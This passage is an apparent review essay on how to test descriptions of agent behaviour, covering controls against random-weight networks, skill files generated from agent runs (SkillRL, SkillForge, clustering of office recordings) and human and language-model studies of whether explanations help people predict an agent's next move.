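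For claims about learning, an untrained network is a better comparison than a uniformly random agent. Its random initial settings might make it prefer "left" on nearly every square, producing a tidy "moving left" cluster that a uniformly random agent would not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many methods for looking inside networks produce convincing explanations even for networks with random weights. In one demonstration, a simple probe read the sentiment of film reviews from an untrained language model with some success. A result can therefore be well above chance but no better than the result for an untrained network.

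The same paper also suggests a comparison with partly trained versions of the agent. If "crossing lava" scores just as well for a version that can't yet reach the far side, the description doesn't capture the learned skill.

Testing many descriptions raises the chance that a worthless one passes by luck. The dead fish in the brain scanner seemed to respond because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number. If an analyst tests 12 worthless descriptions and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, assuming the tests are independent. A stricter pass mark, such as one that gives each description a 0.05 / 12 chance of passing by luck, brings the overall chance back to about 5%.

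#### New situations

The analyst should test the description on whole runs set aside before anyone writes it. Setting aside randomly chosen steps may not be enough, because neighbouring steps of one run are so alike that a description written from half of them would probably fit the other half too. The analyst should also test the description in rooms with a different layout, where it may be less accurate than on ordinary runs.

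Interventions need a control because any change can disrupt an agent. Besides moving the gap, the experimenter can make a change of similar size that shouldn't matter under either description, such as moving a wall in a corner the agent never visits. If this changes the agent's route as much as moving the gap did, the agent's response to the moved gap is weak evidence for either description.

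## Giving the description to another agent as instructions

Another test of a description is to give it to a second agent as instructions and see whether that agent does better. Developers of language-model agents already do something similar, though to improve performance rather than to get explanations. They use skill files, which an agent can read while it works. Each file describes a skill by giving its name, when to use it and the steps to follow. People write many skill files by hand, but a language model can also write one from the records of earlier runs.

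### From records to instructions

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt used to produce such files. A language model receives the records of several runs and writes one file, with sections for when to use the skill, what must be true beforehand, the steps, common mistakes and a final check. If the runs show different approaches, the model must pick the most reliable one. A skill file can therefore leave out what an agent usually did and keep something it did only once.

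One task was to speed up a shopping website. The checkout needs the user's details, some settings, and a profile that the server can request only once it has the user's details. An agent that received cleaned-up logs of earlier runs requested the details and settings together, waited for both, and then requested the profile. Checkout took 915 milliseconds, over the 800-millisecond limit. Another agent received a skill file based on the same runs, with the advice to start a request as soon as the data it depends on arrives. It requested the profile without waiting for the settings, and checkout took about 712 milliseconds.

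### Skills that an agent calls by name

*SkillRL* trains an agent by reinforcement learning while giving it written skills. The agent is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, turns the agent's successful runs into strategies and its failed runs into lessons, and the system adds the relevant skills to the agent's prompt. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks and one of the agent's environments, the trained agent succeeded on 89.9% of tasks, compared with 77.6% for an agent trained by the same method without skills.

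The skill texts alone don't explain this gain. Before reinforcement learning, o3 also wrote 7,500 demonstrations of how to use the skills in ALFWorld. Without these demonstrations, success fell to 65.2%, below the result with no skills.

*SkillForge* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used no demonstrations. The agent's prompt lists only the name and a one-line summary of each skill. To read the rest, the agent has to call the skill by name, so each use of a skill is recorded. In one run, the agent was carrying a tomato to a microwave when it called "Open Then Heat". The skill's full text was an instruction to open the door, put the object inside and heat it. The agent then opened the microwave and heated the tomato.

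With the same small model, this system reached 93.6% on ALFWorld. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 72.7% for SkillRL and 66.1% for training without skills.

The system also looks for skills that need revision. Each skill gets the score

score = (1 − p) × (1 − 0.5^(n/20))

where p is the success rate of runs in which the agent called the skill, with more weight on recent runs, and n is the number of calls. If p is 0.6, the score is 0.20 after 20 calls and 0.35 after 60. A language model reviews the skills with the highest scores and either keeps or rewrites them.

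This score can penalize a useful skill because it doesn't adjust for task difficulty. Suppose one skill raises success on difficult tasks from 40% to 60%, and another makes no difference on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without it. After 60 calls, the useful skill scores 0.35 and the useless one 0.09, so the useful skill goes to review first.

### Skill files from clusters

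In these systems, a language model reads the runs and decides for itself what counts as a skill. In *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, Hao and Li use clustering instead. Their main dataset contains 2,000 artificial recordings of office work on a computer, with 12 known skills and 8,290 segments whose true boundaries are also known. The method has four steps:

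1. It turns each action into 15 numbers. Ten of them mark the type of action, such as a click or a paste, and the others give the screen position, the time, the length of any typed text and the amount of scrolling.
2. It cuts the recording wherever the distance between two neighbouring actions exceeds 1.545.
3. It summarizes each segment by the mean and variance of each of the 15 numbers, and groups segments with similar summaries into eight clusters.
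4. It uses the resulting skill names in prompts to train a language model to predict the sequence of skills for a task.

The cuts found 80% of the true boundaries, but only 42% of the cuts were at a true boundary. A change in the type of action gives a distance of √2 (about 1.41), which is slightly too small to cause a cut by itself. A change of type combined with a long move across the screen is enough to cause one, even if the user is still doing the same thing.

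In five of the eight clusters, at least 95% of the segments belonged to a single true skill. But those five clusters contain only 40% of all segments, and most of these come from one skill, document editing.

| Most common true skill | Segments | Share of all segments | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | 2,803 | 34% | 100% |
| Four other pure clusters together | 513 | 6% | 100% |
| Monitoring status | 264 | 3% | 66% |
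| Reviewing content | 2,176 | 26% | 46% |
| Sending messages | 2,534 | 31% | 28% |

The two large mixed clusters contain 57% of the segments. The label "sending messages" is wrong for 72% of the segments in the last cluster.

The high purities are also less impressive than they look, because the segments vary so little. All 2,803 document-editing segments follow one of two action sequences, which differ only in whether the user scrolls at the end. The other four pure clusters contain only five different sequences between them. Recordings of real work would vary much more. The purities also come from segments cut at the true boundaries, so they don't measure how well the method would group segments it cuts itself.

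Hao and Li then trained Qwen3-8B, another open language model, on 1,275 prompts that contained the skill names. For each prompt, the model generated eight answers, and training favoured those that a second model scored above the group's average. Accuracy at predicting each skill in a sequence rose from 18.5% to 20.5%. Always guessing the most common skill, document editing, was right 34.9% of the time. On WebArena, a separate set of web-browsing tasks, training reduced accuracy from 55.8% to 44.2%.

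The generated skill files predicted sequences slightly better than a simple hand-written table of which skill usually follows which. With all 2,000 recordings, the files had an edit distance of 0.528 and the table had one of 0.569. Edit distance is the share of a predicted sequence that would have to change to make it correct. Guessing from frequency was better than both, at 0.485.

Some text in the files has no basis in the recorded actions. In the pure data-transfer cluster, every segment goes from copying to switching applications to pasting, and some end with a scroll. The sample file for data transfer adds a confirmation step and instructions to compare the pasted values with the originals. This is sensible advice for an office worker, but none of those segments include these steps. The file also names cluster 6 as its source, but the results table lists data transfer as cluster 3 and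 cluster 6 as a mixture. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a system that links each written lesson to its source evidence, so an agent can check that evidence before using the lesson.

### Copying before pasting

The mean and variance of a segment don't depend on the order of its actions. Suppose each action is represented by two numbers, so a copy is (1, 0) and a paste is (0, 1).

| Segment | Actions | Mean | Variance |
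|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, then paste | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Paste, then copy | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

The distance between the two summaries is zero, so the segments must be in the same cluster. But copying and then pasting duplicates the selected text, while pasting first inserts whatever was already on the clipboard. An agent that followed the steps in the wrong order would put the wrong text in the document.

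Including the time of each action doesn't solve the problem. If the actions happen at times 0.4 and 0.5, the mean time is 0.45 in either order. The method summarizes each number separately, so it loses the order of the actions. The covariance between "paste" and time would preserve the order, because it is +0.025 if the paste comes second and −0.025 if it comes first.

Hao and Li think the missing order is a likely reason for the poor predictions. It would explain the language model's result less well than the results of two smaller networks they trained directly on representations of the segments, because the language model received the skill names as text.

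### When skill files help and when they harm

Jiang and colleagues compared how agents did on programming and other computer tasks when given skill files, cleaned-up logs of earlier runs, or neither. The skill files and the logs came from the same runs. A language model labelled the main reason for each success or failure. The table covers 528 matched sets of three runs.

| Result or label | No material | Cleaned-up logs | Skill file |
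|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 59.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% |
| Failure in setting up the software | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong algorithm | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Ran out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Misapplied or ignored a skill | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Success guided by a skill | 10.4% | 0.4% | 61.6% |

Skill files beat the logs by 6.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.4. Their advantage over no material was only 2.8 points, with an interval from −2.3 to 8.0, so it could be due to chance.

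According to the labels, the files worked by giving the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, in 65.7% of cases, and by supplying missing knowledge in 4.5%. The labels need some caution because the language model put 10.4% of the runs with no added material, and so no skill file, under "success guided by a skill". A person checked the categories and the examples behind them, but not all the labels in the comparison.

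The average also doesn't show that a file's effect depended heavily on the runs it was based on. Jiang and colleagues wrote each file from five runs and varied how many of those had succeeded. With OpenAI's Codex agent on one set of command-line tasks, success was 59% without a file, 75% with files based on five successful runs, and 52% with files based on five failures. For both agents on all three sets of tasks, files based only on successes raised the success rate, and files based only on failures lowered it.

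The writer also needed to know which runs had succeeded. In one comparison with Google's Gemini agent, where three of the five source runs had succeeded, files from a writer who knew the outcomes led to 75% success, compared with 40% for files from a writer who didn't and 50% for no file. Both writers had the same records of what the agent did. Good advice depends heavily on knowing the outcomes, because the writer has to decide which habits are worth copying, but a description of the agent's habits shouldn't depend on them so heavily.

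As the number of available files grew from five to 100, the average share of relevant files among those the agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but their success rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. The agents often opened several files, and some of those not counted as relevant may also have helped. An agent opening a file and then succeeding is therefore weak evidence that it needed that file.

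### Causal, incidental and harmful use

SkillForge tries to make this distinction by reviewing each run. A language model reads the skill, the task, the outcome and a record with the calls marked. It labels the use "causal" if the skill directly caused the success or failure, "incidental" if the outcome had nothing to do with the skill, or "harmful" if the skill made things worse. It also gives a one-sentence reason, and the label goes to the model that decides whether to rewrite the skill.

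The labels are judgments about what would have happened without the skill, but nobody reruns the task without it. In the tomato example, the agent had already named heating as its next step in its reasoning before the call, so it might have opened the microwave without any advice.

Repeated runs can at least limit how many "causal" labels are correct. Suppose an agent succeeds in 85 of 100 runs with a skill and would succeed in 80 without it. If "causal" means that a successful run would otherwise have failed, the skill caused at least five of the 85 successes and at most 20, because only 20 runs would have failed without it. If the reviewer labels 60 successes as causal, at least 40 of those labels are wrong. The range is wide because the skill may make some runs succeed and others fail, and the overall success rates reflect only the net effect.

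### What the second agent's results say about the first

If a skill file helps a second agent, it probably contains useful information. Yang and colleagues gave a larger model the skills from a small model's training, without training the larger model further. The larger model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 26.4% to 32.9%, close to the 34.3% it reached with skills from its own training. The skills evidently did not depend on the model whose runs produced them.

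Some of the useful information may come from the writer, though. When the small agent in *SkillRL* served as its own teacher, it succeeded on 42.5% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.9% when o3 was the teacher. The teacher also writes the demonstrations, so the gap isn't due to the skill texts alone. The gap was much smaller for a much larger agent, Kimi-K2.5, which reached 88.5% as its own teacher and 91.4% with o3. A file can therefore be useful because a capable writer knows how to do the task, even if the file describes poorly what the first agent did.

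An added text can also help for reasons unrelated to its meaning, such as by making the agent work in a more orderly way. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests for this by changing the summaries of past experience that an agent receives. The experimenters empty a summary but keep its heading, garble its key parts, replace it with irrelevant text, or fill it with meaningless symbols. If an agent does as well with the symbols as with the original description, its improvement is not evidence for that description.

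A description that passes this control may still be wrong about the first agent. Suppose an agent in the grid room always follows walls, and the walls happen to lead it to the gap in the lava. The instruction "find the gap, go through it, then head for the goal" would help a second agent, but it misdescribes the first, which never looked for a gap. The true description, "follows walls", could make the second agent perform worse in a room where the walls lead elsewhere.

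A failure is just as hard to interpret, because the description is only one of several things that could be at fault.

| Possible fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The description | Files based only on failed runs lowered success | Have another writer describe the same runs |
| The format | In one SkillForge test, an agent that couldn't call its skills by name succeeded 77.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% with calls and 79.3% with no skills | Present the same content in another way |
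| The second agent | Agents misapplied or ignored skills in 10% of runs with skill files | Give the same file to a different agent |
| The training | Hao and Li's model got worse on WebArena | Provide the file without further training |

The file is much more likely to explain the second agent's decisions than the first's, because the second agent reads it. An experimenter can test this by removing the instruction to open the microwave first, repeating the run many times, and counting how often the agent still opens it.

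To learn about the first agent, an analyst should measure how closely the second agent imitates it, not how often the second agent succeeds. *Skill-Pro* contains a calculation that could be adapted for this. Before accepting a rewritten skill, the system computes

ρ = P(recorded action | state, new text) / P(recorded action | state, old text)

A ratio of 2 means that the new text makes the recorded action twice as probable. The system combines these ratios with a measure of how well each run went, so it favours texts that make successful actions more likely. An analyst testing a description could leave out that measure and compare how probable the recorded actions are with the description and with no text. This would be a prediction test in which the second agent predicts the first agent's actions. A description that made the first agent's mistakes more probable would then score well, even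 though it would make a bad skill file.

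## How people judge the descriptions

Researchers have also tested descriptions of agents on people, asking them which explanation they prefer, how confident they feel, and what they expect the agent to do next. An explanation can do well on one of these measures without doing well on the others.

### What readers prefer

An early study, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), relied on ratings. Sixty people played Frogger, a game about a frog crossing a busy road and a river, and explained their moves. The experimenters collected more than 2,000 of these moves and trained a neural network on them to write its own explanations. Participants then watched videos of single moves and rated the network's explanation alongside one picked at random from the collection. They rated how human each explanation seemed, how well it justified the move, how much it helped them understand the move, and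 how much confidence it gave them in the frog.

The random explanation is a good control because it is fluent but belongs to another move. An explanation that people rate above it probably suits the move on the screen. However, the moves in the videos came from human players rather than a trained policy, so even perfect ratings couldn't show that the explanations were faithful to an agent's decisions.

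Admoni and colleagues compared SySLLM's written summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that selects important and varied moments from an agent's runs. Their results cover 192 people recruited online. Each person watched two minutes of an agent that had to unlock a door, rated both summaries on eight qualities, and chose the one that better reflected the agent's policy. The written summary got higher ratings on every quality, and 75.5% of participants chose it.

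One participant commented that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that the written summary explained why. Explanations like this make text appealing, but the participant couldn't check whether the stated reason was what made the agent turn. An invented reason for an aimless turn might well have been just as satisfying.

People also preferred the cluster-based explanations from Rishav and colleagues to ones based on whole trajectories. They could have preferred the short segments just because they were short, so this doesn't show that the method chose the right cluster.

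Zhang and colleagues measured both preference and prediction in their simulated rescue. Their 29 participants, mostly university students, compared explanations of the same move from four sources:

- a language model that had the decision tree's path to the move
- a language model that had a sample of the agent's states and actions
- a template that put the path's tests into words
- a human expert

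People clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the path explanations, and the path explanations to the template. They had no significant preference between the path explanations and the ones based on sampled states and actions, although the ones based on samples gave the wrong strategy much more often when a move was ambiguous.

In this part of the study, the animation also showed what the agent did next, so participants could compare each explanation with later behaviour. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still rated it as equal or better, reasoning that it could be right about an agent with a different policy. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people are too generous to explanations. They don't report how many participants reasoned this way, so it's unclear how common such generosity is.

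### Confidence in what?

"Confidence" means something different in each study. The Frogger raters judged the frog's ability to do its task, Admoni and colleagues asked people how sure they were of an answer, and Liu and colleagues asked how well people felt they understood. An accurate description of an agent that keeps walking into lava should make people less confident in the agent but more confident that they understand it.

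Liu and colleagues gave about 50 students the graphs that CAPS produces, in which arrows for the agent's actions connect labelled groups of states. One graph described an agent in a simple grid and the other an agent in Mountain Car, the task with a car in a valley. The students could ask up to three "what if" questions and see how the agent would behave. They rated their confidence from 0 to 3 before and after.

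| Environment | Confidence rose | Confidence fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 15 (29%) | 10 (20%) | 26 (51%) |
| Mountain Car | 21 (48%) | 8 (18%) | 15 (34%) |

In the grid, 22 of the 26 students whose confidence didn't change had started at the highest level. The paper's abstract reports an increase for at least 68.2% of users, which is higher than these results show. The study had no comparison group without a graph, so some of the increase could come from spending time on the task. The questions may also not be comparable, because the first seems to have asked about the environment and the last about the agent's behaviour.

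Students' confidence did not reliably predict their accuracy. In the grid, 55% of the 31 students who started at the highest confidence level correctly answered how many steps the agent would take, compared with all nine who started at level 1. Liu and colleagues suspect that the confident students thought they already understood the environment and didn't consult the graph. In Mountain Car, all eight students whose confidence fell still correctly identified the agent's action in a given state.

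### Picking out the right agent

Admoni and colleagues gave the same 192 people a recognition task. Each person received either written summaries or highlight videos and matched each summary or video to one of three 20-second clips. The three questions covered an agent that headed efficiently for the key and door, one that acted at random, and one that could see only nearby squares.

Readers of the text and viewers of the videos both recognized the agents better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent. Readers were more confident than viewers about the short-sighted agent. People strongly preferred the text, but it gave them no clear advantage in recognizing the agents.

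Text and video may still differ in how informative they are, because with about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The video group also had a simpler job, matching one video to another, while readers had to imagine how the described behaviour would look. But the agents were very different, so the task doesn't show whether a summary would help someone distinguish two competent agents with slightly different habits.

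### Predicting the next move

Predictions measure more directly what a reader has learned. In another study by Liu and colleagues, 163 online workers saw a single frame from Mountain Car. Those with a graph first picked the group of states that they thought matched the frame. They were then told the correct group and predicted the agent's next action.

| Material | People | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
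|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Graph without labels or pictures | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph with written labels | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best graph, but the table gives 70% and 16%. CAPS has a large advantage even by the table's figures.

Only one of the 33 people without a graph was right, whereas someone guessing among the three possible actions would be right about a third of the time. The car can't build up enough speed to reach the flag on the right by accelerating towards it, as a newcomer might expect, so the agent does something less obvious. The graphs were especially useful here because they corrected that expectation. They would probably add less in a task where people can already guess what the agent will do.

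This test also penalizes vague labels. A reader can find the group labeled "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly" only if that label fits the frame better than the others. But once readers find the group, they can read the likely action from its arrow, so the score measures how well they can use the graph rather than how well they could predict the agent's actions without it.

Readers can also be wrong about the agent even when they correctly predict what the explanation would do. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning predicted actions in Ms. Pac-Man from a decision tree that imitated the agent. An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's action. The tree played better than the agent, so the two can't have behaved identically. If, for example, readers matched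 the tree 90% of the time and the tree matched the agent 80% of the time, the readers' accuracy about the agent could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

#### Predictions in the rescue study

Zhang and colleagues asked their participants to predict the agent's next move, read an explanation, and predict again. They report the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a correct answer under one condition divided by the odds under another, where the odds are p / (1 − p) and p is the probability of being correct. They give the same three ratios in the main text and the appendix but match them to different comparisons.

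| Path explanations compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Explanations from sampled states and actions | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| The template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

Path explanations led to significantly better predictions in all three comparisons, whichever version is right. The size of the benefit is less certain. If 30% of answers were correct without an explanation, an odds ratio of 4.0 would mean 63% were correct with one, and an odds ratio of 14.2 would mean 86% were.

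The appendix is more likely to be right. Participants made about four times as many predictions without an explanation as with any one type, so the comparison with no explanation should have the smallest standard error, and the ratio of 14.2 is the one that does. It also makes sense for the template to come closest to the path explanation, because both contain the same tests.

The discrepancy affects whether the study shows that a poor explanation is worse than none. By the main text's figures, the odds of a correct prediction with an explanation based on sampled states and actions were 0.28 times the odds with no explanation (4.0 / 14.2). By the appendix's figures, they were 0.78 times the odds with no explanation (14.2 / 18.1), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study therefore doesn't establish that these explanations made people's predictions worse.

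Predictions were not significantly less accurate with path explanations than with the expert's explanations. But the comparison depends on only 16 pairs of answers in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other didn't. The reported p-value corresponds to a 10–6 split, which is too little evidence to conclude that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

The task was also fairly easy to solve from the explanation alone. Participants received an explanation of the agent's latest move and were instructed to predict its next move according to that explanation. The results show that people can make a correct short-term prediction from a good explanation, but not that they could predict the agent's behavior in a new situation without another explanation.

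### Errors that readers miss

In both parts of the study, participants also marked statements they thought were false. Their marks weren't significantly related to the actual hallucinations, with an odds ratio of 1.6, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which doesn't rule out fairly good detection. Developers still have no reason to rely on readers to catch errors, and the researchers sensibly recommend preventing errors when generating the explanation.

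Real hallucinations had no significant effect on predictions either. This is plausible because an invented detail about rubble in a distant room may be irrelevant to the agent's next move. An explanation that names the wrong strategy can make predictions less accurate than such a detail would, even if it contains no invented facts.

In one comparison, when participants thought they had seen a hallucination in a path or expert explanation, their odds of predicting correctly were 0.18 times as high as when they did not. They may have ignored sound explanations because they distrusted them, but poor understanding could also have caused both the suspicion and the wrong predictions.

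None of these results measures over-reliance, which is following an explanation when it is wrong, and an average can hide it. Suppose 40 out of 100 people predict correctly before reading an explanation and 60 do afterwards. The explanation may have corrected 20 people and misled nobody, or corrected 40 and misled 20. Zhang and colleagues collected predictions before and after each explanation, so an analyst could separate these cases by counting the correct predictions that became wrong, especially after explanations that named the wrong strategy.

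### Language models as judges

Human studies are slow, so researchers also use language models to evaluate explanations. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank three explanations of the same move: one based on the path, one based on sampled states and actions, and one based on the current state alone. GPT-4o received the explanations in random order and ranked them on one criterion at a time, such as correctness or whether the explanation identified the strategy. It also received the true explanation, which a program had generated from the agent's hand-written rules.

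For GPT-4's explanations of rescuing agents, GPT-4o ranked the explanation based on the path first for correctness 50% of the time, compared with 29% for the one based on sampled states and actions and 21% for the one based on the current state. In Pacman, however, the explanation based on the current state ranked first for correctness most often, at 40%, compared with 32% for the one based on the path.

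GPT-4o's rankings and people's preferences differ partly because the tasks were different. GPT-4o compared each explanation with a correct answer, while people rated helpfulness using only the animation and their own judgment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a language model is a better judge than a person.

No program can generate the correct answer for a trained network in this way, because nobody has written down the network's strategy. A language model that judges explanations without that answer might reward the same assumptions that led to the mistake. For example, a judge that shared GPT-4's rescue assumption would probably approve of a rescue explanation for an agent that was exploring. This is conjecture, but it is a good reason to have the model predict the agent's moves from the explanation instead, since an analyst can check those predictions against new runs.

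### Why a vague description can score well

Suppose a reader watches ten runs in the grid room. The agent goes through the gap in the lava in eight of them and turns back in the other two. "Looks for a way across" fits all ten runs, while "passes through the gap" fits only eight. A reader who penalizes contradictions would score the vague description higher, even though the specific one gives a much better idea of where the agent will go.

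This advantage follows from the scoring rule and doesn't depend on how people think. It may help explain why SySLLM's summary of a random agent, with its heading "Predictable Behavior", did so well with the experts.

Readers may also fill in missing details. One reader might take "looks for a way across" to mean that the agent tries every square along the lava, while another might imagine it heading straight for the gap. Both could then feel that the description matches what they see. In the rescue study's interviews, participants imagined other policies that would make an explanation correct. This supports the idea only indirectly, because those explanations were wrong about the strategy, not just vague.

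To test directly whether readers fill in details that a description leaves out, a study could give two groups different descriptions of the same segments. The first group would read a vague one, such as "looks for a way across", and the second a specific one, such as "follows the lava to the gap and then goes down". Everyone would rate the description, draw the route they expect, and state how confident they are. If readers fill in details, the first group should draw very different routes but feel about as confident as the second. None of the studies above made this comparison.

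### When an imperfect description still helps

Zhang and colleagues argue that an explanation needs to be only "faithful enough to be *useful*" for its purpose and audience. People successfully use rough ideas of what other people, pets and robots want to predict what they will do, even when those ideas do not accurately describe how they decide. This is a good defence of using imperfect descriptions to make predictions, but how well it holds depends on which details are wrong and what the reader needs to predict.

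In one test, GPT-4 predicted the agents' next moves from its own explanations. For ambiguous moves, the explanations based on sampled states and actions usually described the agent as a rescuer. Predictions from these explanations were correct 80% of the time when the agent was a rescuer but only 5% of the time when it was exploring, because the two strategies called for different next moves.

An explanation can be correct but describe too little of what the agent will do next. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its current goal, every path explanation GPT-4 wrote named the strategy and the goal correctly, but only 40% of GPT-4's predictions were right, compared with 80% when the goal was more than one move away. An explanation such as "it is clearing the rubble in this room" is little help in predicting the agent's moves once the rubble is gone.

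Each of these figures comes from a language model and only 20 decisions, so they may not hold for people. Still, they suggest that a description is most useful when the agent will keep pursuing the same goal for several more steps. When the agent is three squares from the gap, "crossing the lava" may be enough for a reader to predict its route, even if the network has no lava-crossing module. Once the agent is across, the reader needs a different description to predict which goal it will choose.
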